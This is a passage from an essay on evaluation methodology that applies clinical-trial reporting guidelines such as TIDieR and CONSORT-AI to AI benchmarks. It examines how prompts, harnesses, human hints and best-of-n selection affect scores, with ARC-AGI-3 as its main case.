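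Items 9 and 10 of the TIDieR checklist distinguish tailoring from modification, and a phrase like "we adjusted the prompt as needed" could mean either. A doctor who raises a dose by a rule in the protocol is tailoring the treatment. A modification is a change to the study itself, usually one that nobody foresaw. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, slow computers and poor internet connections left seven general practitioners without working software, so they and the research team faxed a paper version back and forth. A reader who didn't know this would attribute the results of the faxed version to the software.

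The TIDieR guide treats whatever the comparison group received as an intervention too, and asks researchers to complete the checklist separately for each group. It says "usual care" is not a sufficient description, because a treatment can look more effective when the comparison group gets very little. Researchers often neglect this advice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 214 trials in children, in which descriptions of standard care scored an average of 5.81 on the TIDieR checklist, compared with 8.45 for the treatments under test. "Lawyers working without AI" is insufficient for the same reason as "usual care", since it doesn't say what the lawyers had to work with.

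### Providers' skill, and how many providers there were

*CONSORT Statement for Randomized Trials of Nonpharmacologic Treatments* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2017) updates a 2008 extension of CONSORT for treatments such as surgery, rehabilitation and psychotherapy. Its items on describing a treatment match TIDieR, but it covers the people who deliver the treatment in more detail. Researchers following it report which centres and providers were eligible, and they include this in the abstract along with any important change from the planned treatment. They also report how they standardised the treatment, for example with a manual, training or supervision, and whether the same providers treated both groups.

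If different people deliver the two treatments, a difference between the people can look like a difference between the treatments. Using the same people in both groups removes that problem. In one osteopathy trial, for example, every practitioner trained for two days to deliver both the real treatment and a sham version. But the comparison is still unfair if they have much more experience with one treatment, as when a surgeon has done one operation for twenty years and learned the other last month. The same problem arises in AI studies when a company's engineers set up both their own system and a competitor's.

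The number of providers matters as well as their skill. Patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes, which trialists call *clustering by provider*, and the extension covers how researchers allow for it. If each provider treats *m* patients, clustering multiplies the variance of a group's average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between providers. Suppose ten therapists treat twenty patients each and ρ is 0.05. The multiplier is 1.95, so the 200 patients provide only as much information as about 103 patients with a therapist each. Recruiting more patients for the same ten therapists helps less and less. Even with thousands, they could not provide more information than 200 such patients.

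The formula applies directly to lawyers who each review several contracts. It also shows a weakness of most AI arms. When one engineer writes the prompt for the whole arm, the arm has one provider. Testing that prompt on ten thousand contracts gives a very precise estimate of its performance but almost no information about how another engineer's prompt would have performed. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a psychotherapy trial in which nine of the eleven therapists delivered 97% of the therapy, whereas few AI evaluations have even nine independent prompt writers.

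### What researchers planned and what participants received

The 2010 edition of CONSORT covered the treatment's design and how researchers actually administered it in a single item. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) separates the two. Under item 13, researchers should describe the intervention and the comparator in enough detail for others to repeat them. Under the new item 24a, they should report what the groups actually received, including who delivered it, whether participants adhered to it and whether providers followed the protocol.

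*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* justifies the new item by citing a review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, of which only 14% reported how surgeons had actually performed the operation. As an example of good reporting, it reprints results from a trial for shoulder pain. Of 174 patients assigned to an exercise programme, 138 completed it and 29 completed part of it, and two physiotherapists swapped groups because of staffing problems. Readers can use such figures to tell whether a treatment had little effect because it was weak or because patients received little of it.

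For an AI arm, item 13 would cover the intended prompt, scaffold and model, and item 24a would cover the restarts, crashes and corrections during the run. The handbook warns that researchers with explanatory aims may monitor and support a treatment so closely that nobody can reproduce its benefit under ordinary conditions. An AI system that ran without failure because two engineers watched it has the same problem.

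Item 24b covers co-interventions, the other care that each group received during the trial. In a trial of hydroxychloroquine for covid-19, 43% of the patients on the drug also took antibiotics, as did 36% of the comparison group. Readers can use these figures to judge whether the difference could have affected the result. But a review of 164 cardiovascular trials found that 71% reported co-interventions inadequately, and those trials showed larger treatment effects on average. One would expect this pattern if unreported care had inflated the effects, but it isn't proof, because careless researchers may also make other mistakes.

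### When unequal help counts as bias

Cochrane, which produces reviews that combine many trials, publishes a tool called RoB 2 (the second version of its risk-of-bias tool) to help reviewers decide which trials to trust. One part of the tool covers deviations from the intended interventions, and the judgement depends on which effect the reviewers want to know.

Some reviewers want to estimate the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not it is followed. They look for deviations that arose because of the trial, such as a doctor compensating with extra appointments because they know a patient is in the comparison group. They treat these deviations as a source of bias if they were unequal between the groups and probably affected the outcome. They don't count a patient stopping a drug because of side effects, since the patient would have done so anyway. Other reviewers want to estimate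 the effect of following the treatment as specified. They check whether important treatments outside the protocol were balanced between the groups, and whether failures of delivery or adherence could have changed the result.

Suppose an engineer gives a contract-review system a hint whenever it stalls, while the lawyers in the expert arm work without help. If the protocol doesn't mention hints, they are deviations caused by the study itself that favour one arm, and a reviewer has good grounds to suspect bias. If the protocol includes the hints, they are part of the intervention, and the study can pass this part of RoB 2 even though no customer will ever have the engineer. This is because a reviewer can only identify deviations by comparing what happened with the researchers' own definition of the treatment.

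*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds on SPIRIT, a general protocol guideline under which researchers list in advance the additional care they will permit or prohibit. A similar list of permitted help for the AI system and for the lawyers would prevent most arguments about whether a particular hint was allowed. It would also show before the study whether one side would get more help than the other.

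### Support for the trial and support in routine use

Trials of health websites and apps raised the question of whether the human help provided would still be available afterwards, which seldom comes up in drug trials. Eysenbach (2011), in *CONSORT-EHEALTH*, argued that name, dose and route may be enough to identify a drug treatment, but that a website needs a much fuller description. The guideline expands CONSORT's single item on the treatment into twelve subitems.

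Subitem 5-x covers human involvement, including technical assistance. Researchers report how many professionals took part, their expertise, what help they gave, when they gave it and who initiated it. Subitem 5-xi covers prompts, meaning letters, emails, calls and text messages that remind patients to use the application, not instructions to an AI model. Subitem 5-xii covers co-interventions such as training sessions and support. For all three, Eysenbach notes that researchers may need to distinguish the level required for the trial from that required for routine use, and to discuss the difference when they consider how far the results generalise.

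Suppose nurses make weekly calls to every participant in a trial of a smoking-cessation website, but the health service plans to offer the website alone. As with the vendor's engineer who rewrote every prompt, disclosing the calls isn't enough. Readers need to know the level of support in both the trial and the planned service to see that the trial measured the effect of a service they won't get.

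The guideline ranks reminders and co-interventions as "essential" to report but human involvement only as "highly recommended". The rankings come from a survey with 55 responses, in which an item became essential if at least half of the respondents gave it the highest rating. This ranking makes little sense for AI studies, because an engineer who corrects the AI's work may affect the system's score much more than a reminder does.

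### Medicine's rules for AI

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added fourteen items to CONSORT for trials of AI. Six items in this extension, called CONSORT-AI, concern the intervention itself and are numbered 5(i) to 5(vi). SPIRIT-AI, the counterpart for trial protocols by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, has the same six items in the future tense, so a reader can compare what researchers intended with what they later reported.

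Under item 5(i), researchers state which version of the algorithm they used, whether earlier studies used the same one and whether it changed during the trial. Under items 5(ii) and 5(iii), they describe how they obtained, selected and prepared the input, such as a scan, and what they did when it was of poor quality or missing. Under item 5(v), they specify the output, which could be a diagnosis, a probability or an alarm. Under item 5(vi), they explain how people used the output. For example, if a system reports the probability that a mole is cancerous, the trial report should give the probability above which doctors removed the mole.

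Item 5(iv) comes closest to covering the hidden human work in AI evaluations. Under this item, researchers state whether a person handled the input and what expertise this took. Liu and colleagues give two examples, a clinician who selects regions of a tissue slide for an AI system to interpret and an endoscopist who chooses which video clips a polyp detector will process. A pathologist who picks the suspicious region has already done part of the diagnosis, so a hospital without a good pathologist may get worse results from the same software. Without this information, readers may also be unable to tell whether an error occurred because the system failed or because a person departed from the instructions.

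CONSORT-AI discusses "continuously evolving" systems, which keep training on new data after release, but leaves them out because there were no known tangible examples in healthcare in 2020. That reason is weaker now, because many AI systems change during use even when their models are not retrained. For example, if a scaffold saves notes about each contract and reads them before reviewing the next, the hundredth review comes from a different system than the first.

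Two reviews show how well researchers follow the six items. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) assessed 65 trials of medical AI, many of which involved images or endoscopy. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) assessed 74 reports of trials in which people used generative AI, nearly always a language model.

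| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5(i) Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23.0% |
| 5(ii) How researchers obtained and selected inputs | 97% | 12.2% |
| 5(iii) Poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| 5(iv) Human handling of inputs | 97% | 33.8% |
| 5(v) Output | 100% | 94.6% |
| 5(vi) How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51.5% |

Some of the contrast comes from scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as fulfilled if it didn't apply to the trial, while Ko and colleagues excluded those items. Ko and colleagues also broke each item into detailed questions and gave credit only if a report answered all of them. A report that names the exact model but omits whether the model changed during the trial therefore fails item 5(i), so the 23.0% figure may understate the share of reports that identified the model. When Ko and colleagues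 instead averaged the share of questions answered, item 5(iv) rose to 68.7%, but item 5(iii) reached only 5.3%.

The kind of AI being tested explains many of the other omissions. A hospital can set a minimum resolution for scans before a trial begins, but researchers can't check in advance the quality of what users will type into a chatbot. Ko and colleagues therefore distinguish omissions that researchers could have avoided from items that don't fit generative AI. They also found that the CONSORT-AI checklist leaves out important details. It has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, which only 27.0% of the reports included.

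Reporting also depended on who used the AI. All 23 reports of trials with clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of the 38 reports of trials with patients or other laypeople did. The laypeople needed the explanation more because they had less knowledge to help them catch a mistake.

It's unclear how much the checklist improves reporting. Nine of the reports Ko and colleagues reviewed cited CONSORT-AI, and these met 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the others. But researchers who look up a guideline are probably more careful to begin with. Citing it also made no clear difference to whether they reported the version. Martindale and colleagues found that only three of 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI. The checklist's item numbers still follow the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which, according to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, researchers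 should no longer use.

### Fixing the function or the form

Most of this guidance judges fidelity by whether every site does what the manual says. Penelope Hawe, Alan Shiell and Therese Riley challenged this view in *Complex interventions* (2004). They proposed that researchers fix the function of each component, meaning the job it does, and let its form vary from place to place. One of their examples is a programme to educate patients about depression. Instead of handing out the same information kit everywhere, which fixes the form, each site would inform its patients in a way that suits their language, literacy and culture. A clinic that gives the standard kit to patients who can't read it delivers the same form as every other site but doesn't educate them.

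In these terms, ARC Prize kept the form constant by running every developer's model in the same plain harness, while Martin and colleagues kept the function constant by writing prompts to suit each model.

Researchers comparing an AI system with a lawyer can often equalise only the function of each component. The lawyer learns about the client in a meeting and asks questions, while the system gets several pages of instructions with every contract. Requiring both to use the same pages would make the comparison look strict, but it would also make the lawyer work in an unusual way.

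However, a function such as "explain the client's needs to the reviewer" could mean one paragraph of background or a month of engineering, and a researcher who has seen poor results can describe almost any extra help as serving the original purpose. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating the function and a limit on effort in the protocol, and by reporting the exact form of the intervention that each arm received.

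To keep a treatment's function constant, researchers also need some idea of which parts produce its effect. Hoffmann and colleagues ask researchers to explain the rationale for the essential elements, so that others can distinguish these from incidental ones, such as the colour of a capsule. Psychotherapists have argued for decades about which parts of therapy work. Engineers usually have to run experiments to find out which parts of a prompt work.

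### What carries over to AI

Some of these rules are easier to follow with AI than in medicine. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, researchers rated a sample of 80 taped sessions to check whether therapists kept to the protocol. An AI company can save and search every prompt, response and intervention by staff. It can also copy a prompt exactly, which nobody can do with a therapist. Since every user gets the same prompt, variation in skill between providers matters when someone writes the prompt, not each time someone uses it.

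Using the same prompt does not guarantee the same treatment. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, and many run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change or withdraw them. Chemists can remake a drug from an old trial, but outsiders can't restore a model that its owner has deleted. Researchers who keep one version for the whole study get a result for that version, which may be obsolete when they publish. If they accept updates, their result describes a mixture of versions. CONSORT-AI and CONSORT-EHEALTH cover reporting which of these happened, but they don't settle which is better.

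Rules about providers need more adapting for AI systems. A surgeon's years in practice have no counterpart in a model, and treating the amount of training data as experience would be misleading. The rules fit the people who work with the model, including those who write prompts, supervise runs and use the output. A study that describes the model in detail but omits these people has misapplied the guidance.

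None of the checklists specifies what an arm should contain. Cruz Rivera and colleagues say that their guidance "does not aim to be prescriptive about the methodological approach", and the other checklists also cover reporting, not the choice of treatment. Two teams could test the same contract-review system, one with an engineer who corrects the prompt for each contract and one without. Both could complete all twelve TIDieR items truthfully but report very different scores for the system. The right design depends on the estimand, which researchers have to choose before they fill in a checklist.

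## Prompts and scaffolds written before the test

People who build and test AI systems disagree publicly about what an AI arm should contain, mostly about the prompt and scaffold written before the test. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI tests. The games and the human baseline have not changed since then, but engineers have connected models to the games through many different harnesses.

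A player of one of these games sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy and works as a tutorial. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed the first time they saw it. It published 25 games and withheld 110. The foundation uses half of the withheld games, the "semi-private" set, to score commercial models and the other half for a competition.

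To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human tester took on a first try by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions. The AI loses no points for reasoning, writing programs or discarding plans, however long it takes, so a harness could help it considerably with this work.

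### How a scaffold raises a score

A scaffold's prompt can supply knowledge of the task. The foundation's own prompt tells the model little more than that it is playing a game and should win. A longer prompt might explain that the first level teaches the controls and that restarting makes sense only after a loss. These facts don't solve any particular game, but a player without them would waste more moves learning them.

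Memory matters more as the game goes on. A model sees nothing from earlier requests unless the scaffold includes it in the new one. Every screen has 4,096 cells and a game can last hundreds of moves, so the full record soon becomes too long for the model to process. The scaffold's designer decides whether the model sees the latest screens, a summary of the older ones or its own notes. A team at Duke University, which worked with the foundation before the launch, let the model write short programs to search the record of its moves.

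A model with programming tools can also build a working copy of the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues designed a harness called Schema for this, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. Failed plans in the copy don't lower the score, whereas a few dozen failed moves in the real game could ruin a level.

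Repeated attempts raise scores more mechanically. Under Schema's rules, any game that scores below 80 gets a second run with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the higher score counts. This would raise the average even if the second setup were no better than the first, because a rerun can replace an unlucky low score but can never lower a score.

Scaffolds also contain rules for choosing among answers or ideas. One example is Retrodict, a harness listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects outside submissions. Before the model uses a move on a supposed rule of the game, Retrodict makes it show that the rule would have reproduced everything recorded so far.

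*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) compares two harnesses around the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first, also called Continual Harness, saves notes, rewrites its own prompt and turns procedures that worked into small programs it can run again. It scored 20.54% on the public games, while the other harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% despite completing more levels (70 against 64). Hermes could also save programs, but it mostly wrote throwaway code and then wrote much the same code again. On the levels it completed, Hermes used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness.

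The rules partly explain that last contrast. Karten's team stopped Continual Harness whenever it exceeded five times the human number of actions on a level, so its average could not have come near 15. Hermes had a much looser limit. The difference in scores still holds, though, because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions earns less than 4%.

### Preparation for one test

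The foundation at first decided to publish official scores without any harness. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a harness can prepare a system too closely for the test in two ways. Someone may build it while looking at the public games and then report its score on those same games, or build it for ARC-AGI-3 in general, with strategies or tools that suit only this kind of puzzle. In both cases the score partly measures the designer's intelligence, and the foundation wanted to measure the model's. Its human testers had no strategy briefing or outside tools. It also expected that a truly general AI would not need people to prepare it for each new task.

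To show how far such preparation can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, so all the credit belongs to the people who found them. The foundation's "Human Intelligence Harness" entry on the community leaderboard, apparently the same demonstration, has a score of 95.3%.

The paper's other evidence is harder to interpret. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

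The foundation concluded that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and reply through the official interface, since it played TR87 very well once it had a suitable strategy. That seems right. It also concluded that a harness's gains on games its builders have seen do not carry over to games they haven't. TR87 is a poor example, because it was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. If anything, the jump to 97.1% shows their work carrying over to a new game, though not to every new game, as BP35 shows. An agent by the same four Duke researchers scores 50.2% on the full public set in ARC Prize's community list, which is consistent with a harness that helps a great deal with some unfamiliar games and hardly at all with others.

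"General" and "task-specific" are therefore better understood as the ends of a scale. The replay harness is useless for any new game. The Duke harness works for some new games and might work for other tasks too, because many tasks require searching a long record. A feature that summarises old conversation when it gets too long helps with almost any long task and can be designed without any knowledge of ARC-AGI-3.

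### What the official setup discarded

That last kind of feature caused the dispute with OpenAI. In the spring, the foundation had reviewed 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why they failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. OpenAI's engineers reviewed their next model's games in the same way after that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. They had expected better from a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

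OpenAI traced much of the trouble to two features of the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the setup discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

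OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale. The increase is the combined effect of both settings and a small third change, which was to set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly the same here because the record consists mostly of grids in which each character is one token.

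The official setup gave the model a way to remember. GPT-5.6 Sol was told in its prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could have written its plans there. But OpenAI trains its models to think in private and expects that thinking to remain available. The missing notes could therefore be considered a failure of the model, which had been told what would be kept, or of the setup, which removed something the model had learned to rely on. The human testers could remember their plans between moves, which supports OpenAI's view. But they had no written transcript, so neither setup gave the model quite the same conditions as the foundation gave people.

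### Two harnesses with separate labels

In September 2026 the foundation began reporting results under two conditions. ARC Prize's testing policy defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, such as keeping private reasoning between requests. The change came with the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's engineers could set to reason more or less before each move.

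| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The familiar figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results for each harness, so they compare maximum effort with high effort. The adapter adds 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and about 80 when both run at low effort. The effect of more reasoning also depends heavily on the harness. It changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter, where there is almost no room left for improvement. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort.

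With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But the foundation used only one run per condition, so chance could account for some of the difference.

People often dropped these labels when they quoted the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its opening summary that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Much of the press compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web admits it did. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra improved on Sol by 55 points, not 92. The adapter can't explain those 55 points, which are still an enormous gain in two months.

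A later OpenAI model showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an adapter score of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

### One model, seven setups

Many people have used the 25 public games, so one model's scores can be compared across a range of scaffolds. All the scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four come from Rodionov's October 2026 study, which compared a general coding agent with one designed for these games.

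| Setup | What people supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Short prompt, recent moves, the model's own notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Private reasoning kept, old material summarised | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent | Files, programming tools, images of the screen, a general description of the games | 89.6% |
| The same, with one new instruction | Advice to stop and report difficulties | 91.0% |
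| The same, with scripted restarts | A script that restarts a lost game | 93.3% |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | A method for writing the game as a program, second runs for low scores | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's specialised agent | Records sorted by level and attempt, a required written account of the game | 97.9% |

The model ran at maximum effort in every row except Schema's, where the first runs used the setting one step lower and the second runs used maximum. No one trained it further between rows. Someone who saw only the first row would think the model nearly hopeless at these games, though in the last row the games look too easy for it.

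The largest step, from 38.3% to 89.6%, comes with a general agent rather than a harness made for ARC-AGI-3. The agent, which Rodionov also ran on labyrinths and command-line jobs, uses Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. But this row differs from the one above in several ways. The model could write programs and look at pictures of the screen. It could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas the foundation stops a model at five times the human number of actions. It also received a description of the objective, the controls and the use of restarts.

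Rodionov counts this description as part of the environment, not the agent. This makes sense for comparing agents, since they all got the same description and it contains no rules or solutions for any particular game. But the foundation had designed the games so that players would have to discover the goal themselves. Someone who compares the 89.6% with an official score therefore credits the agent with a few things that a person told it.

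Rodionov made the general agent by simplifying one designed for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The instruction about stopping also came from experiments on those games. This doesn't make the agent specialised, and the instruction helped on labyrinths too. But "general" describes where the agent can run, and doesn't imply that it was developed without ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

In every condition Rodionov tested, the specialised agent beat the general agent given the new instruction. The lead shrank from about 18 points with the older GPT-5.5 to 7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, but scores near 100% leave room for only small gaps. The specialised agent lost 28% fewer points than the general agent with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 76% fewer with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, so by this measure its advantage grew. The smaller lead therefore does not by itself show that strong models will soon make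 specialised scaffolds pointless.

The two agents differ in how they sort their records, who restarts a lost game, whether the model must keep a written account of the rules and how the prompts follow one another. Rodionov warns that these differences "remain bundled", so the comparison can't show whether any one of them caused the lead. The extra test with scripted restarts isolates one difference, but the others haven't been tested separately. The specialised agent also spent about four and a half times as much on computation as the general agent with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and about one and a half times as much in the strongest condition.

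In an earlier study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), Rodionov tried to measure the effect of each part of such a bundle by comparing four agents. The first described each game in words. The others wrote the game as a program, tidied that program at intervals, or had to make it reproduce every recorded observation. A stronger model or more reasoning often made more difference than these additions. But all four agents organised the game in the same specialised way, so the study could not show how much that helped. The October study therefore compared them with a general agent.

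More preparation can worsen performance. In the October study, some agents practised on seven tutorial labyrinths before the scored one. This practice lowered the scores of both agents that used GPT-5.5, at both levels of effort, but usually raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

### When a later model does the scaffold's work

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a scaffold that went out of date. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. The system combined the o1 model, given additional training in programming, with a selection procedure that engineers had written by hand. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs that the model had also written. It then grouped programs with the same outputs, ranked them and picked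 the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed. It earned 213 points, which placed it roughly in the middle of the field.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, without this procedure, and it earned 395.64 points, enough for a gold medal. On Codeforces, a programming contest site with chess-style ratings, the hand-written procedure raised o1-ioi's estimated rating from 1807 to 2214, and o3 reached 2724 without it. On some problems, o3 did a version of the engineers' work unprompted, writing a slow, simple program whose answers it could trust and checking its fast program against it.

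o3 still used a simple selection strategy, although people sometimes say it needed none. For each Olympiad problem, OpenAI had o3 write about a thousand programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. A person chose that rule too, although it contains no knowledge of programming. The paper also doesn't report results for o3 with the old procedure added, so it shows that a better model can beat an older one with a good scaffold, but not whether the scaffold would have helped the better model.

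*ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and that OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without being asked. Whether such reasoning belongs to the scaffold or the model therefore depends on the year. A 2023 study that counted it as human help and a 2025 study that counted it as the model's own ability could both have been right. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses for its games to become part of models in the same way.

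### A few paragraphs of character

Sometimes the only preparation is a prompt. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time and then decide which was the person. In one condition, the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the character. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% with the character and 38% without it.

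The second condition still had a prompt, which told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The 37-point difference for GPT-4.5 therefore measures the effect of adding the character, not the effect of prompting in general. The character gave the model no tools, memory or extra attempts. It specified what sort of person to imitate, and the model could evidently follow that choice but did not make an equally good one on its own. Headlines did not distinguish between the two conditions, although "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" is accurate only for the first and misleading for the second.

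### Three ways to score the same model

Some people want to score a model with as little human preparation as possible. Their case is strongest when the test measures how well the model copes with something new. If a person who knows the test decides what the model should remember or try first, that person has done some of the coping, and the human comparison group had no such help. Using the same plain interface for every model also keeps a comparison of companies' models from becoming partly a comparison of their engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with its latest API and two additional settings* grants OpenAI's point that every benchmark also measures the setup, but notes that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the model alone. A model can also score well in the plain harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in it two months after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

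Still, somebody chose the 175,000-character figure and decided to remove private reasoning but keep visible notes. A different, equally simple choice would have produced different scores and perhaps a different ranking of the models.

OpenAI argues that a model should be tested in the setup it was built for. Developers train a model to work with certain features, and everyone who uses it through the developer's products has them, so removing them tests a setup that nobody uses. This argument is especially strong for the two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute because they contain no information about puzzle games. The foundation objected to harnesses as preparation for its test, and a feature that summarises long conversations in ChatGPT was not built for that test. The weakness of the argument is that it lets the developer, which gains from favourable settings, decide what counts as the normal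 setup. If every company's model runs with its own adapter, a comparison of the models is also a comparison of the adapters.

Others would score the whole system, because that is what people use. A law firm that buys a contract-review product needs it to find missing liability clauses reliably, whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. The foundation accepts this approach for some purposes. It keeps the community leaderboard because better harnesses have economic value, and it pays prizes for systems built for its games. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first of these prizes to Tufa Labs, for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as the Duke harness does. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Entrants can't see the games used in the competition, so a harness that only replayed human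 solutions to the public games would gain nothing.

All three camps could reject the replay harness, which suggests that their disagreement is narrower than whether scaffolds count. Much of it is about whether the preparation carries over to new tasks. If it does, and it comes with the product, leaving it out makes the system look worse than it will be in use. Including preparation that doesn't carry over misleads buyers about what they will get. Researchers can measure this by freezing the scaffold and testing it on new tasks. Retained reasoning would probably do well in such a trial. The Duke harness did well on TR87 and badly on BP35. The "introverted young person" prompt might do well with strangers in a chat window but wouldn't help with a supply contract.

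The rest of the disagreement is about what people want the score for, and evidence about whether preparation carries over can't settle it. A score obtained with little preparation is more useful for forecasting whether AI will manage jobs for which nobody has yet built a harness. A buyer or a safety official, as in the contract-review example, has reason to count more of the preparation. No score is perfect for a firm that intends to write its own scaffold, because neither a minimal harness nor a competitor's adapter resembles what its engineers will build.

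The choice of harness can change which model looks best. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. On this evidence, a customer who will use each model through its maker's own tools has little reason to prefer either, but one who plans to run both through the same simple software might try Fable first.

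## Hints, retries and selection during and after the run

A person can change an AI system's score without editing its output, by telling it to try again, pointing it toward a better approach or choosing which of its answers to submit. Prompts and scaffolds remain in files that people can inspect later, but these decisions often leave no trace, because the answer graders see is exactly what the system wrote.

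### Picking the best of several attempts

Suppose a system has a one-in-five chance of answering any question correctly and makes several independent attempts at each. If p is the chance that one attempt is correct, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, this comes to 67% for five attempts and 99% for twenty. Someone who always recognises a correct answer can raise the score from 20% to 99% by reading twenty answers to every question, although 80% of the system's answers are still wrong.

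A system that chooses among its own answers needs a way to check them, and the check will make mistakes. Suppose 20% of the system's answers are correct, the check passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. In 100 attempts, 18 of the 20 correct answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones pass, so 18 of the 42 passing answers, or 43%, are correct. More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass, but they can't raise the score above 43%.

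| Who picks | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The system, with a check that passes 30% of wrong answers | 18% | 40% | 43% |
| The system, with a check that passes 10% of wrong answers | 18% | 54% | 69% |
| A person who always recognises a correct answer | 20% | 67% | 99% |

The formula overestimates accuracy when some questions are harder than others. If the system has a 40% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and no chance on the rest, its average is still 20%, but five attempts with perfect selection raise it to only 46%.

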